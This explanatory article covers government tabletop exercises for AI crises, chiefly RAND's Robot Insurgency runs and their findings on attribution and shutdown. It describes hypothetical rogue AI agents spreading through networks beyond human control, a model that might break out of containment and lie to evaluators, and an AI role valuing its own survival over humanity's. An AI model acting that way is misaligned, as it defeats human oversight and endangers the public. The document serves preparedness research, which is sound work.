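# Tabletop exercises for AI crises: how governments rehearse them and what the results show

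## What is a crisis tabletop exercise, and why use one for AI?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles talk through their response to an invented crisis, without deploying anything. Emergency planners have long used them to prepare for hurricanes and pandemics. Since about 2020, researchers and governments have also used them, along with longer simulation games, to rehearse national security crises that artificial intelligence causes or makes worse.

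*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, Robot Insurgency, which the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Ten or more people, including current and former US officials, play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council that advises the President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A briefer reports a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, and nobody knows who is responsible. The committee debates what to recommend to the President. The scenario then moves forward a week, and the committee learns that the attack came from AI agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own, which nobody controls. They have spread through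 networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, so the committee must reconsider its recommendations. A session takes two hours, and participants need no preparation.

### Types of exercise

American emergency planners take their vocabulary from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP), a doctrine for governments and organisations of every size. The current edition (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk about strategy, policy and plans, and operations-based ones, in which they carry out part of a response in real time, even if they only open communications or mobilise staff. The table lists the five types that matter most for AI crises. It omits workshops, which produce a document such as a plan, and drills, which check a single function.

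| Type | Family | What participants do | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion | Listen to presentations on plans, legal powers or ideas, with little interaction | Nothing |
| Tabletop exercise | Discussion | Work through problems that a facilitator puts to them as a scenario unfolds | Nothing |
| Game, including the wargame | Discussion | Make decisions under set rules, often in competing teams, and explore the consequences | Nothing |
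| Functional exercise | Operations | Run a command centre in real time while controllers feed in events | Messages and orders; planners usually simulate the movement of people and equipment |
| Full-scale exercise | Operations | Respond together on site, often as several agencies | People and equipment |

Tabletop exercises are hardest to distinguish from wargames. A wargame is a simulation in which players' decisions change what happens next, usually against opposing players. FEMA's "game" is a wider category, since it lets designers script the consequences beforehand. Robot Insurgency is not a wargame, because RAND wrote both turns in advance and the AI agents are loose in the second whatever the committee chose in the first. RAND is not strict about the terms, and titles its web page on the series *"Day After" AGI Games* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across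 nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ). Players' decisions don't change a fixed script, so the exercise cannot show whether those decisions would have worked. It can show what players wanted to do, where they disagreed, and what they tried to use but did not have.

Cost rises along the same range, from seminars to full-scale exercises, according to FEMA's training page *Continuum of Exercises*. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex over several years, and it describes full-scale exercises as a place to carry out plans that people may have first developed in discussion. In such a series, a tabletop exercise usually comes early.

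### Four purposes

Under FEMA's definition, the discussion in a tabletop exercise may build understanding, identify strengths and weaknesses, or "achieve changes in perceptions" about plans and policies. RAND presents its AI games as a way to prepare policymakers, anticipate risks, test strategies and refine decision-making. A single exercise can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

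A tabletop exercise works as training if participants handle a later crisis, or at least a later exercise, better than similar people who never took part, because they know which decisions are theirs and whom to call. Enthusiastic feedback from participants is weak evidence that the training worked.

A test requires a plan and a standard for judging the response. Because a useful test finds faults for the organisation to fix, the HSEEP process ends with an after-action report, which describes the exercise, its findings and its recommendations, and a list of corrective actions that FEMA expects organisations to carry out. A tabletop exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to order a shutdown, but it won't reveal that the shutdown switch is broken. FEMA lists validating plans among the goals of a tabletop exercise, which seems to overstate what a discussion can do. Discussion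 can show that people interpret a plan the same way and think it sensible, without showing that they could carry it out.

Some exercises explore a problem that nobody yet understands well enough to plan for. They succeed if the organisers come away with a question, an option or a disagreement they had not thought of, preferably one that recurs with other players and holds up in later research. An evenly divided group may be more useful for this than one that agrees. In Robot Insurgency, for example, Smith and colleagues set out to learn which issues participants had to judge, which capabilities they wanted, and which playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) still needed to be written.

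An exercise meant to persuade succeeds when participants change their views and act on them, for example by hiring staff or funding a programme. This is also the purpose for which organisers can most easily misjudge their success, because a change of mind is not evidence that the new view is right. The organisers chose the crisis, and spending two hours in a vivid catastrophe may make it seem more likely than it is. A participant who leaves alarmed could have learned something true about the government's weaknesses or only absorbed the scriptwriter's assumptions.

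### From the Cold War Game to the Day After method

AI crisis exercises trace back to RAND, where two divisions built rival simulations of the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both were called the Cold War Game, and CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, dates the work to 1954–1956. The mathematicians wanted a game they could reduce to the tables of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The social scientists thought history, culture and psychology would not fit in such tables, so they designed a freer, more realistic political game.

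The archival history *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) records that the mathematicians' game went nuclear several times. In one playing, the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison recalled that its players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", that those who had called for bold policies in print turned cautious when they had to make the decisions, and that the players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

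The history treats the contrast as evidence that a realistic game engages players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement. That may be so, but the two games also differed in their rules and players, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of realism. Two teams in the same building gamed the same conflict in the same years and got opposite results, and it is safe to conclude that the designers' choices had a great deal to do with the difference.

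The social scientists' version was the one that spread, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department among others. Two members of the division, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), named three benefits in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*: it educated players, tested strategy ahead of real events, and revealed problems for research. Very senior US officials took part in one series of such games, Sigma, which ran from 1962 to 1967, and each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to an account in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

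The lighter format that AI planners later borrowed dates from the early 1990s. The Soviet Union had broken up, its nuclear arsenal now lay in more than one new state, and RAND was studying for the US Air Force how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) explain that they chose their method by ruling out the others. A literature review would have covered only people who publish. Interviews took too long. A questionnaire's results would have depended on its wording, and without a random sample its percentages would have looked more precise than they were. The team also considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, but rejected it because each session might develop differently, leaving no common basis for comparing the groups. Running the game would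 also have kept the researchers too busy to observe it.

They settled on what they called case-study exercises. Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the President and worked through three steps. On "The Day Of", something critical changed in the nuclear balance. On "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Participants then went back months or years to "The Day Before" and asked what policies, adopted now, would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. Planners now call this last step backcasting. Each step ended in a memo to the President. RAND's AI exercises follow the same general format, with two short turns and a look back at the end.

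In total, 239 people took part in at least one of four such exercises, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Millot and colleagues did not claim statistical relevance, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington. There is some reason for caution even about that, because their attendance table shows that about three in ten participants came from the two institutions behind the project. RAND supplied 39, and 32 came from the Air Staff, the headquarters staff of the Air Force, which paid for the study. However, the team had deliberately invited critics, journalists and congressional staff, including 20 people from Capitol Hill, and a lopsided sample is less of a problem when the aim is to find the range of opinion than when it is to measure how many people hold each view.

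The next major use was closer to the problem of AI. In January 1995 the US Secretary of Defense set up a board on information warfare, meaning attacks on and through computer networks, and RAND ran a Day After exercise for the board six times by June. The scenario was a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia around 2000, with attacks reaching American infrastructure. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, thought the method suited a subject so new, loosely defined and technical that most policymakers needed a basic education in it. Telecommunications and information-systems companies also sent people, since industry was building most of the networks. The participants found that the government might not know an attack was under way or who was behind it, and they widely agreed that someone in the President's office should take charge.

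Participants almost always came to see the threat as more serious during the exercise. Molander and colleagues had gone through the same change and attributed it to time spent on the subject, since the longer people looked, the more hard, unsolved problems they found. The 1995 exercises were exploring the problem and persuading participants at the same time, and the two effects could not be separated because no comparison group spent the same hours on a dull scenario or a briefing paper.

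### The case for rehearsing AI crises

AI planners in the mid-2020s faced a similar but greater difficulty because they had few past cases to study. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AGI was still hypothetical and its definition disputed, and they used gaming to examine a problem whose parts, and the links between them, nobody yet understood. An exercise produces no new facts about AI, because the designers decide how capable the rogue agents are and how far they have spread. But it can show how officials reason about such a situation and what they find missing from their own institutions.

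RAND's second argument is that US policy on AGI will probably evolve through crises that demand a response. AGI's effects could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that Smith and colleagues doubt the government will deal with them mainly through rules passed in advance. Chorev and Predd (2025) give three historical examples of crises changing policy in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could see many of the underlying trends in each case but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take.

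This is a persuasive description of how presidents spend their time, but a weaker argument for exercises in particular. In all the examples, events overran a strategy, but none shows that a rehearsal would have helped. The prospect of crisis-driven policy also doesn't make early legislation pointless. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page, the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it, and some of those tools, such as a legal power to inspect a company's systems, may well need a law.

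*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made the broader case for preparing a year before the Robot Insurgency exercises. It defines AI emergency preparedness as a government's capacity to spot and prepare for AI-related dangers to national security that leave little time to react. The Wasil team modeled their approach on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing what form the next threat will take or when it will come. They did a desk study without players, in which they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the federal government might detect and respond to it, and noted the gaps.

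In their loss-of-control scenario, a company under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to a new model that speeds the work up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model could soon break out of its secure environment, and the evaluators doubt that they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. Several of the ten recommendations would help such concerns reach the government: regular government interviews with staff at the companies building the most capable models, a hotline answered by people who understand AI threats, and auditors stationed inside the companies. Others call for a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills to test these arrangements. The case for these measures is that such scenarios are plausible, not that they are certain. Many scenarios are plausible, however,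 so plausibility alone is not enough for a government to decide which to prepare for first or how much to spend on it. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) extended the call for a preparedness plan to Europe.

Wasil and colleagues proposed drills that would test plans. In 2025 RAND was still asking players which plans to write, so its exercises belong to an earlier stage of preparation.

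### The scenarios

Four kinds of crisis recur in the AI exercises:

- Loss of control: AI systems act outside human direction, and people cannot readily stop them.
- AI-enabled cyberattack: a government, a criminal group or an unknown party uses AI to break into or disable computer systems on a scale or at a speed that defenders cannot match.
- AI-enabled biological threat: somebody gets past the safeguards of an AI model and uses its help to develop a dangerous pathogen.
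- Sudden shift in the US–China race: one side makes, or appears to make, a leap in AI, and the other must decide how to react before it knows whether the leap is real.

RAND's exercise on the race is called Two Moonshots, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe it in a companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential*. An exercise can fall into more than one category. Robot Insurgency, for example, begins as a cyberattack by an unknown party and becomes a loss of control in its second turn. Smith and colleagues combined the two because a rogue AI would act, at least at first, through computer networks.

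## How is an exercise designed and run?

Most of the work on an exercise comes before the session. Under FEMA's HSEEP doctrine, planners settle the purpose first, then the scope, the objectives and what the evaluators will look for, before they write the scenario and the documents for the day. It is easy to get this order wrong because the scenario is the most enjoyable part to write. A team that starts with the scenario may choose objectives to suit it, and may discover after the session that nobody knew what to watch for.

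### Question, objectives and scope

An objective is something participants can visibly do, or fail to do, during the session. An agency with a plan can take its objectives from the plan, for example that the duty officer alerts the minister's office within an hour. RAND had no plan to test, so Smith and colleagues worked from their questions about issues, capabilities and playbooks. These questions are open but specific enough that a note-taker knows what to write down, and each answer points to something a government could do now. For instance, if players cannot decide how to respond until they know who attacked, an agency can invest in faster ways of identifying attackers.

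The scope of an exercise covers its type, participants, place and time. RAND's AGI format has ten to 16 players. Smith and colleagues limited it to two hours with no preparation so that they could repeat it with many groups, because they did not know whose experience would matter. RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team. These took more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND now counts its simulations in the hundreds, which would be impossible if each took as much work as a Sigma game did in the 1960s.

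Short exercises with many players leave little time for depth. If sixteen people share two hours equally, each has seven and a half minutes, and less once the briefings and the facilitator's remarks are counted. In that time a player can state a position and perhaps defend it once, but can hardly draft an order or read a statute.

Large exercises need more planning. FEMA describes up to five planning meetings, the first on the concept, and planners should make no major changes after the last. Planners normally do not play, because they know what will happen. In small organisations they may have to, and must then take care not to give the scenario away.

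### The scenario

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith and colleagues chose the near future because AI was improving so fast that they wanted to see what an early crisis might look like. They tell players to assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. This saves explanation and lets officials reason about institutions they know. But it makes the scenario somewhat lopsided, because AI agents able to take over factories would probably have arrived alongside better AI tools for defenders, which the players don't get. Near-future scenarios also age quickly. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026, so a group playing it now would need new dates and a new account of what AI can already do.

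The second turn usually makes the crisis worse, though sometimes it only pushes events in an unexpected direction. It works best when it removes something the first set of answers relied on. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario built this way for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals exploit a model whose developer has government backing, so ministers can put pressure on the developer. In the second, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and no company can withdraw. A group that relied only on pressuring the developer then needs a new response.

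### Roles and players

RAND asks for light role-play. Someone playing the Secretary of the Treasury represents the interests and duties of that office, but does not have to imitate any real Secretary or follow the department's official positions. This requires no acting talent and lets players draw on knowledge from outside the role. However, a player who steps outside the role too readily will stop defending the department's jurisdiction, and disputes over jurisdiction are part of what slows real governments down.

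Smith and colleagues looked for officials first in offices already engaged in AI policy, then in national security agencies whose responsibilities AGI might affect. They then followed recommendations from invitees and RAND's own AI experts, and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. They wanted both technical and non-technical participants. Recruiting by interest and recommendation is practical, and perhaps unavoidable when participants are senior and busy, but it tends to miss officials who think the subject is overblown, some of whom would help handle a real crisis.

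The mix of players also varied between the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. All 11 players in the fourth group were officials, while the third group had one government staff member among 11 analysts. A concern that came up in both of those groups deserves more attention than one that came up only among analysts. Smith and colleagues often say how many runs a point came up in, but seldom say which kind of player raised it.

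### The session

At the start of each turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then takes the group through its policy objectives, the courses of action that the players' staff have supposedly prepared, and the likely consequences of each. After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response in hindsight, and some groups go on to backcasting.

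A facilitator who plays a role, such as National Security Advisor, can cut off a digression, ask a silent department for its view or demand a recommendation without stepping outside the scenario. The role's authority also lets the facilitator decide which options the group considers, so two facilitators could draw different recommendations from the same group.

An inject is new information given to players during the exercise to change the situation. In RAND's format, most injects arrive in the two briefings. Operations-based exercises need far more injects, and FEMA has planners keep a master list of events that records who sends each message, who receives it, when, and what the recipient should do. The planners also hold contingency injects in reserve in case players do not act. Even for a two-hour tabletop, designers can write down beforehand what they expect players to do. They can then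 see afterwards where they were wrong, and they will find it harder to persuade themselves that they expected the result all along.

*Situation Manual*, a template for the handbook that players receive in HSEEP exercises, sets a few ground rules. Players agree to treat the scenario as plausible and to accept events as presented, and everyone receives information at the same time. Without such rules, experts can easily spend the first hour disputing the scenario. But in an AI crisis, officials might well doubt the first reports, and a company might know of the danger days before the government did. A designer who wants to study either problem has to break the rules, for example by giving one player a message that the others do not get.

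### From notes to findings

During the discussion, a dedicated RAND note-taker listens for what Smith and colleagues call key issues (judgements that the group's decisions depend on), capabilities and playbooks. The note-taker records what players ask for outright and what their discussion implies they would need. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from all the runs of a scenario and write the after-action report.

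An example from Robot Insurgency shows the steps. Players in every run wanted to shut down robots, vehicles and other machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. The analysts turned this doubt into a key issue, which was what options exist for shutting down particular systems instead of all of them. They then derived a capability from the issue, targeted shutdown in cooperation with the companies that make and operate the machines. The matching playbook would explain how to shut systems down without catastrophic effects on the public. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used the same categories for ten runs of a biological scenario with 119 participants, so results from different crises can at least be tabulated together.

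The method has two weaknesses. First, deciding what a discussion "implies" depends heavily on the analyst's judgment, and Smith and colleagues report no check on whether a second analyst would have sorted the same notes in the same way. A simple check would be to have two people sort the notes separately and publish how often they agreed. Second, the final lists don't show how much support each capability had. Targeted shutdown came up in all four runs and the need for communications that a rogue AI could not compromise came up in only one, yet both appear as numbered capabilities. The need raised only once may still be the more important insight, but it is weaker evidence of what officials in general would ask for.

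Evaluators in a FEMA-style exercise work from guides written in advance, which list the critical tasks under each objective. According to *Situation Manual*, they combine these guides with the facilitator's notes and participants' feedback forms. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) lists several ways to analyse the material, including reconstructing the sequence of events, looking for trends and tracing a failure to its root cause. Each corrective action should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, "The emergency office will hold a tested, round-the-clock telephone number for each of the five largest developers by 1 June" would meet these criteria, while "Improve coordination with AI companies" would fail most of them.

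Participants also have different jobs in the two traditions. *Situation Manual* tells players that suggestions and recommended actions are worth more than identifying issues. For RAND's purposes, an unresolved issue can be the most useful result of the exercise. Organisers should tell participants which kind of result they want, because a group that thinks its job is to solve the problem will tend to spend too little time on the points where it got stuck.

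### Design choices and what they cost

As in the 1993 study, RAND puts all its players on one team, which keeps the runs comparable. But nobody in the room is trying to defeat the group. If the players decide to seek China's help against a rogue AI, no Chinese team is there to refuse, stall or ask for something in return.

Rival teams provide that resistance. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI, players with different interests respond to one another's moves. No two games unfold alike, so Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looked for recurring patterns in the experience of people who had facilitated 43 games over four years. This approach is reasonable, but it relies much more on facilitators' impressions than a comparison of identical turns would. Rival teams also need enough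 to do. An early version of a game called The Endgame included a European Union team, but its players apparently found little to occupy them and the organiser then dropped the team, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's critique.

When players can affect one another, someone has to adjudicate, or decide what their moves achieve, using rules, dice or a referee's judgement. RAND's fixed script largely avoids the need for this. In The Endgame, about 40 players announced moves over three rounds and a game master decided the results. Nothing limited what a team could attempt in a turn, so players could not tell whether building chip factories in the Texas desert would take all or part of their move. The designer proposed fixing this with five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A commenter who had played both The Endgame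 and a longer simulation wished that the outcomes of both had not depended on a game master's hurried, improvised decisions.

Firm rules treat every team alike and let others inspect the assumptions. They also build in a theory of how AI develops. If the rules convert computing power into progress at a fixed rate, players will find that computing power is decisive because the rules made it so. Dice add luck, but the designers still choose the odds. A referee can respond to a clever move that no rule foresaw, but the outcome may then reflect one person's opinion of what would happen. When an exercise is used for research, the referee should at least record each ruling and the reason for it, so that readers can separate the players' choices from the referee's decisions.

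Giving players prepared options poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. RAND presents options as coming from the players' fictional staff. This is realistic, since cabinet members seldom start from nothing, and it gets a two-hour meeting to the hard trade-offs quickly. But if most groups choose one of three options, the designers have learned how players rank ideas the designers already had. Without prepared options, players may come up with a fourth idea, or they may flounder for forty minutes. One compromise is to ask for the group's own proposals first and hand out the prepared options afterwards. Smith and colleagues planned instead to supply more material, with better-developed options and finished playbooks for players to criticise.

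Exercises about loss of control are harder to design because somebody or something must play the AI. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents follow a script. They have no known motives, do not communicate and behave the same way in every run. That keeps the runs comparable, but players cannot bargain with the agents or trick them, and the agents cannot respond to attacks.

A human player can take the role of the AI, planning and adapting as the others make their moves. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes doing this in a simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems improve themselves until they surpass the best human researchers. About a dozen people took part, and each half-hour round covered a few months. An initial dice roll gave Adler an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to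 choose. He acknowledged that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. A win for the humans is therefore little evidence that they would beat a real one, while a loss is more informative because even a human opponent was enough to defeat them.

Whoever plays the AI, the other players need to know what they are facing. In The Endgame, some players were unsure whether the three-person AI team represented a superintelligence or human criminals using a model whose safeguards they had broken, two threats that call for very different responses.

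A language model is another candidate. In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game about an Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés, in which an AI system played the hostile state. The purpose, according to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), was to assess whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a prototype platform that uses language models as players. Models are cheap to run repeatedly and do not tire. But developers train their models not to behave like a rogue AI, so a model playing one might make moves that owe more to that training, or to fiction about rogue AI, than to what an uncontrolled system would do.

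Finally, designers must decide whether to change a scenario after seeing it played. Revision makes for better sessions, but each change makes it harder to tell whether a later group behaved differently because of its members or because of the new text. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the organisers of an exercise on AI and animal welfare ran the *AI 2027* game once unchanged to learn its mechanics, ran it again with a new scenario and then altered it further. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Designers can get most of the benefits of both revision and comparable runs by revising freely in trial runs, then keeping the text fixed for the runs they intend to compare.

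Keeping the text fixed also lets designers change one thing deliberately. Smith and colleagues suggested giving future players a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to explore whether it helps. With enough similar groups, some with the capability and some without, this would start to resemble an experiment. It would still measure only whether the capability changed the discussion, unless somebody also adjudicated the results.

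### An illustration: who may order a data centre shut down?

Suppose an emergency office wants to know who may order a private data centre shut down. Before writing a scenario, its planners ask government lawyers to write down the current legal answer, so that observers can compare the players' answers with it. If the lawyers cannot agree, the office has learned before the exercise that the authority is unclear, and it can use the session to find out what officials would assume.

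| Part | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Objective | Within 45 minutes, participants name the official who may order the data centre disconnected, the legal power that official would use, and the person at the company who would receive the order. |
| First inject, at the start | AI agents that nobody controls are running in a commercial data centre and copying themselves to other sites. The owner will disconnect the building only on a written government order. |
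| Second inject, after 25 minutes | The owner reports that the building also holds the patient records of eleven hospitals, which would lose access at once. |
| Decision point, after 45 minutes | Participants complete a one-page order with blanks for the signatory, the legal power and the recipient, or write down why they cannot. |

The first inject rules out the easy answer, in which the company switches off its own machines. The second means the order would harm people outside the dispute, which gives the health department a reason to object. If the signatory also became unreachable at that moment and the group stalled, the observer could not tell whether the hospitals or the missing official had caused the delay.

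The observer's checklist follows from the objective:

- Which official did participants name first, and did anyone name a different one?
- Which legal power did they cite, and does it match the lawyers' answer?
- How many minutes passed before the group settled on a signatory?
- Who would contact the company, and did that person know whom to call?
- After the news about the hospitals, did the group change the signatory, add a condition or drop the order?
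- What did participants ask for that does not exist?

Suppose four groups play the exercise. If they name three different officials, the office has found that senior people disagree about who holds the power. If all four name the same wrong official, they share a misunderstanding that a short legal note to the departments concerned might correct. If all four match the lawyers' answer, the office can move on to a functional exercise to test whether an order would reach the company at three in the morning.

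With a vaguer question, such as "How should the government respond to an AI emergency in a data centre?", the same people could talk intelligently for two hours. Some would discuss China, some the hospitals and some what to tell the public, and nearly everyone would agree that clear lines of authority are essential. The observer would have pages of notes but no way to mark an answer as right, wrong or missing. The after-action report would recommend better coordination, which its writers could have recommended without the exercise.

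## What happened when players acted as the US National Security Council?

RAND's AGI exercises, called Infinite Potential, are probably the largest source of evidence on how American officials and analysts would advise a President in an AI crisis. RAND's reports on five of the scenarios cover 46 of the hundreds of runs so far: four of Robot Insurgency, six of Two Moonshots, ten of Viral Uplift, and 26 of two scenarios about economic and social disruption. Girven also listed a forthcoming report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, and Shamir and colleagues took the format to Europe.

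Some groups in the series have no assigned roles and answer from their own experience. In Robot Insurgency, the exercise most relevant to loss of control, all four groups played the Principals Committee.

### Who played Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results on 22 October. The serving officials, most of them civil servants, came from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations. The analysts came from RAND, other think tanks and universities. In the table, "principals" are people who hold or have held the most senior government posts.

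| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Officials held only six of the 39 places in the first three runs, so those runs mostly show what analysts imagined a cabinet would do. The firmest results are therefore the points that came up in all four runs. But every group worked from nearly the same scenario and the same options from their fictional staff, so some of the agreement may have come from RAND's text.

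### Three suspects, three incompatible responses

In the first turn, players don't know who carried out the cyberattack, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Smith and colleagues found that all four groups argued over who was behind it, because the response they favoured depended on the answer.

If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would keep Beijing from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the US might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the US would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

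A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation against a rogue agent in both countries' networks. Doing one and then the other would not work well either. If the committee mobilises first and the attacker turns out to be a rogue agent, it will have spent the first days antagonising the country whose help it most needs. If it asks for help first and China turns out to be responsible, it will have told the attacker how much damage the attack did. Players learn in the second turn that the attacker was a rogue agent, so any group that had recommended mobilisation would have had to reverse course. Smith and colleagues list what players wanted under each suspicion but do not give each group's final recommendation, so readers cannot tell how many groups were in that position.

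RAND had invited the players to an exercise about AGI, so a rogue AI was an obvious suspect from the start. Officials facing a real attack could take much longer to think of it, particularly if relations with China were already bad. The four runs are therefore good evidence of how people choose among suspects once they are considering a rogue AI, but poor evidence of how soon they would consider one.

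Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is also more complicated when the attacker is an AI agent. One company may have trained the model and a criminal group may have stolen it, while the agents now run on strangers' computers with nobody directing them. The committee could then know who built the agents without knowing whether the builder could stop them. Players seem to have recognised this, since they asked for capabilities to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Several players across all the runs wanted the government to invest in faster analysis, but they were unsure what form this should take. Private AI companies have much of the expertise, and the owners and operators of the affected networks would have much of the evidence.

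Players then looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. They found three:

- harden the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- devise plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

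None of these three steps depends on attributing the attack, so they are good candidates for preparation in advance. Calling them "no-regret" is slightly generous, though. A government that cuts off the wrong data centre may well regret it, and the players worried about the economic and social side effects of emergency measures and wanted someone to estimate them. The third step is a plan, which officials would be writing during the attack.

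Players in every run also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would incline them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A committee in this position feels pressure to act before it knows whom to act against, and the government could therefore end up in a confrontation with China over something China did not do.

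### Similar crises without AI

Exercises about ordinary cyberattacks help show how much of this is due to AI. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed around deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Senior people from government, industry, universities and think tanks again sat as a mock Principals Committee. The attackers were states, and no rogue AI was involved.

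| Attacker in the scenario | Attack and setting | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | How players reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid fails in midwinter as Moscow renews its offensive in Ukraine | A few, indirectly | Very low | Divided over whether to blame Moscow before they had proof |
| China | Poisoned water from a Chicago plant during a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low | Looked for a proportional cyber response and concentrated on Taiwan |
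| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam during fighting in the Middle East | Thousands | High | Called at once for military strikes |

Harding found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind the attack. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not yet identified the attacker. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow anyway because a long delay might fail to deter further action. Others asked how they could justify using force to allies without proof. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against".

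The three games can't show how much of the delay was due to the lack of attribution. The number of deaths, confidence in the attribution and the strength of the opponent all changed at once between games, so players may have moved quickly against Iran because thousands had died, or because Iran is weaker than Russia or China. Harding acknowledges this and wants further games that vary one factor at a time. The players' own explanations are better evidence, since several said they waited because attribution was lacking.

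In the China game, players also seem to have inferred the culprit partly from the timing. Harding found that the move against Taiwan made them question less who was responsible, and the word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript, compared with 11 for "Chicago". The inference was correct in that scenario, but the same habit would be dangerous in Robot Insurgency, where a rogue agent could happen to strike during a dispute over Taiwan and officials would be ready to blame China.

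The attribution problem is therefore not specific to AI. It also arose in RAND's 1995 exercises on information warfare. The shortage of usable tools is not specific to AI either. CSIS players with cyber expertise told their colleagues that a counterattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare, because agencies do not keep such weapons ready. Players in both sets of exercises also struggled to decide what to tell the public.

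The possibility that nobody ordered the attack does seem specific to AI. The CSIS players mostly debated how hard and how soon to hit back, and whether a cyber response would be enough. In Robot Insurgency, attribution also determined whether there was anyone to retaliate against, and whether China was an enemy or a necessary partner. Deterrence makes little sense against agents with no known motives. The RAND players did ask for ways to deter attacks, but they meant attacks by foreign governments that might exploit the chaos.

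The two sets of players also differed over whether intent mattered. Harding was somewhat surprised that the CSIS players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When the organisers raised it, most players said it did not matter, and one explained that they had to deal with results. The RAND players wanted to know whether the attack was an accident and, once they knew that AI agents had carried it out, what the agents were trying to achieve. The difference is reasonable, because a foreign government that poisons a city's water gives its victims grounds to respond whatever its intent, but a committee cannot guess what an AI agent will do next without knowing its goal.

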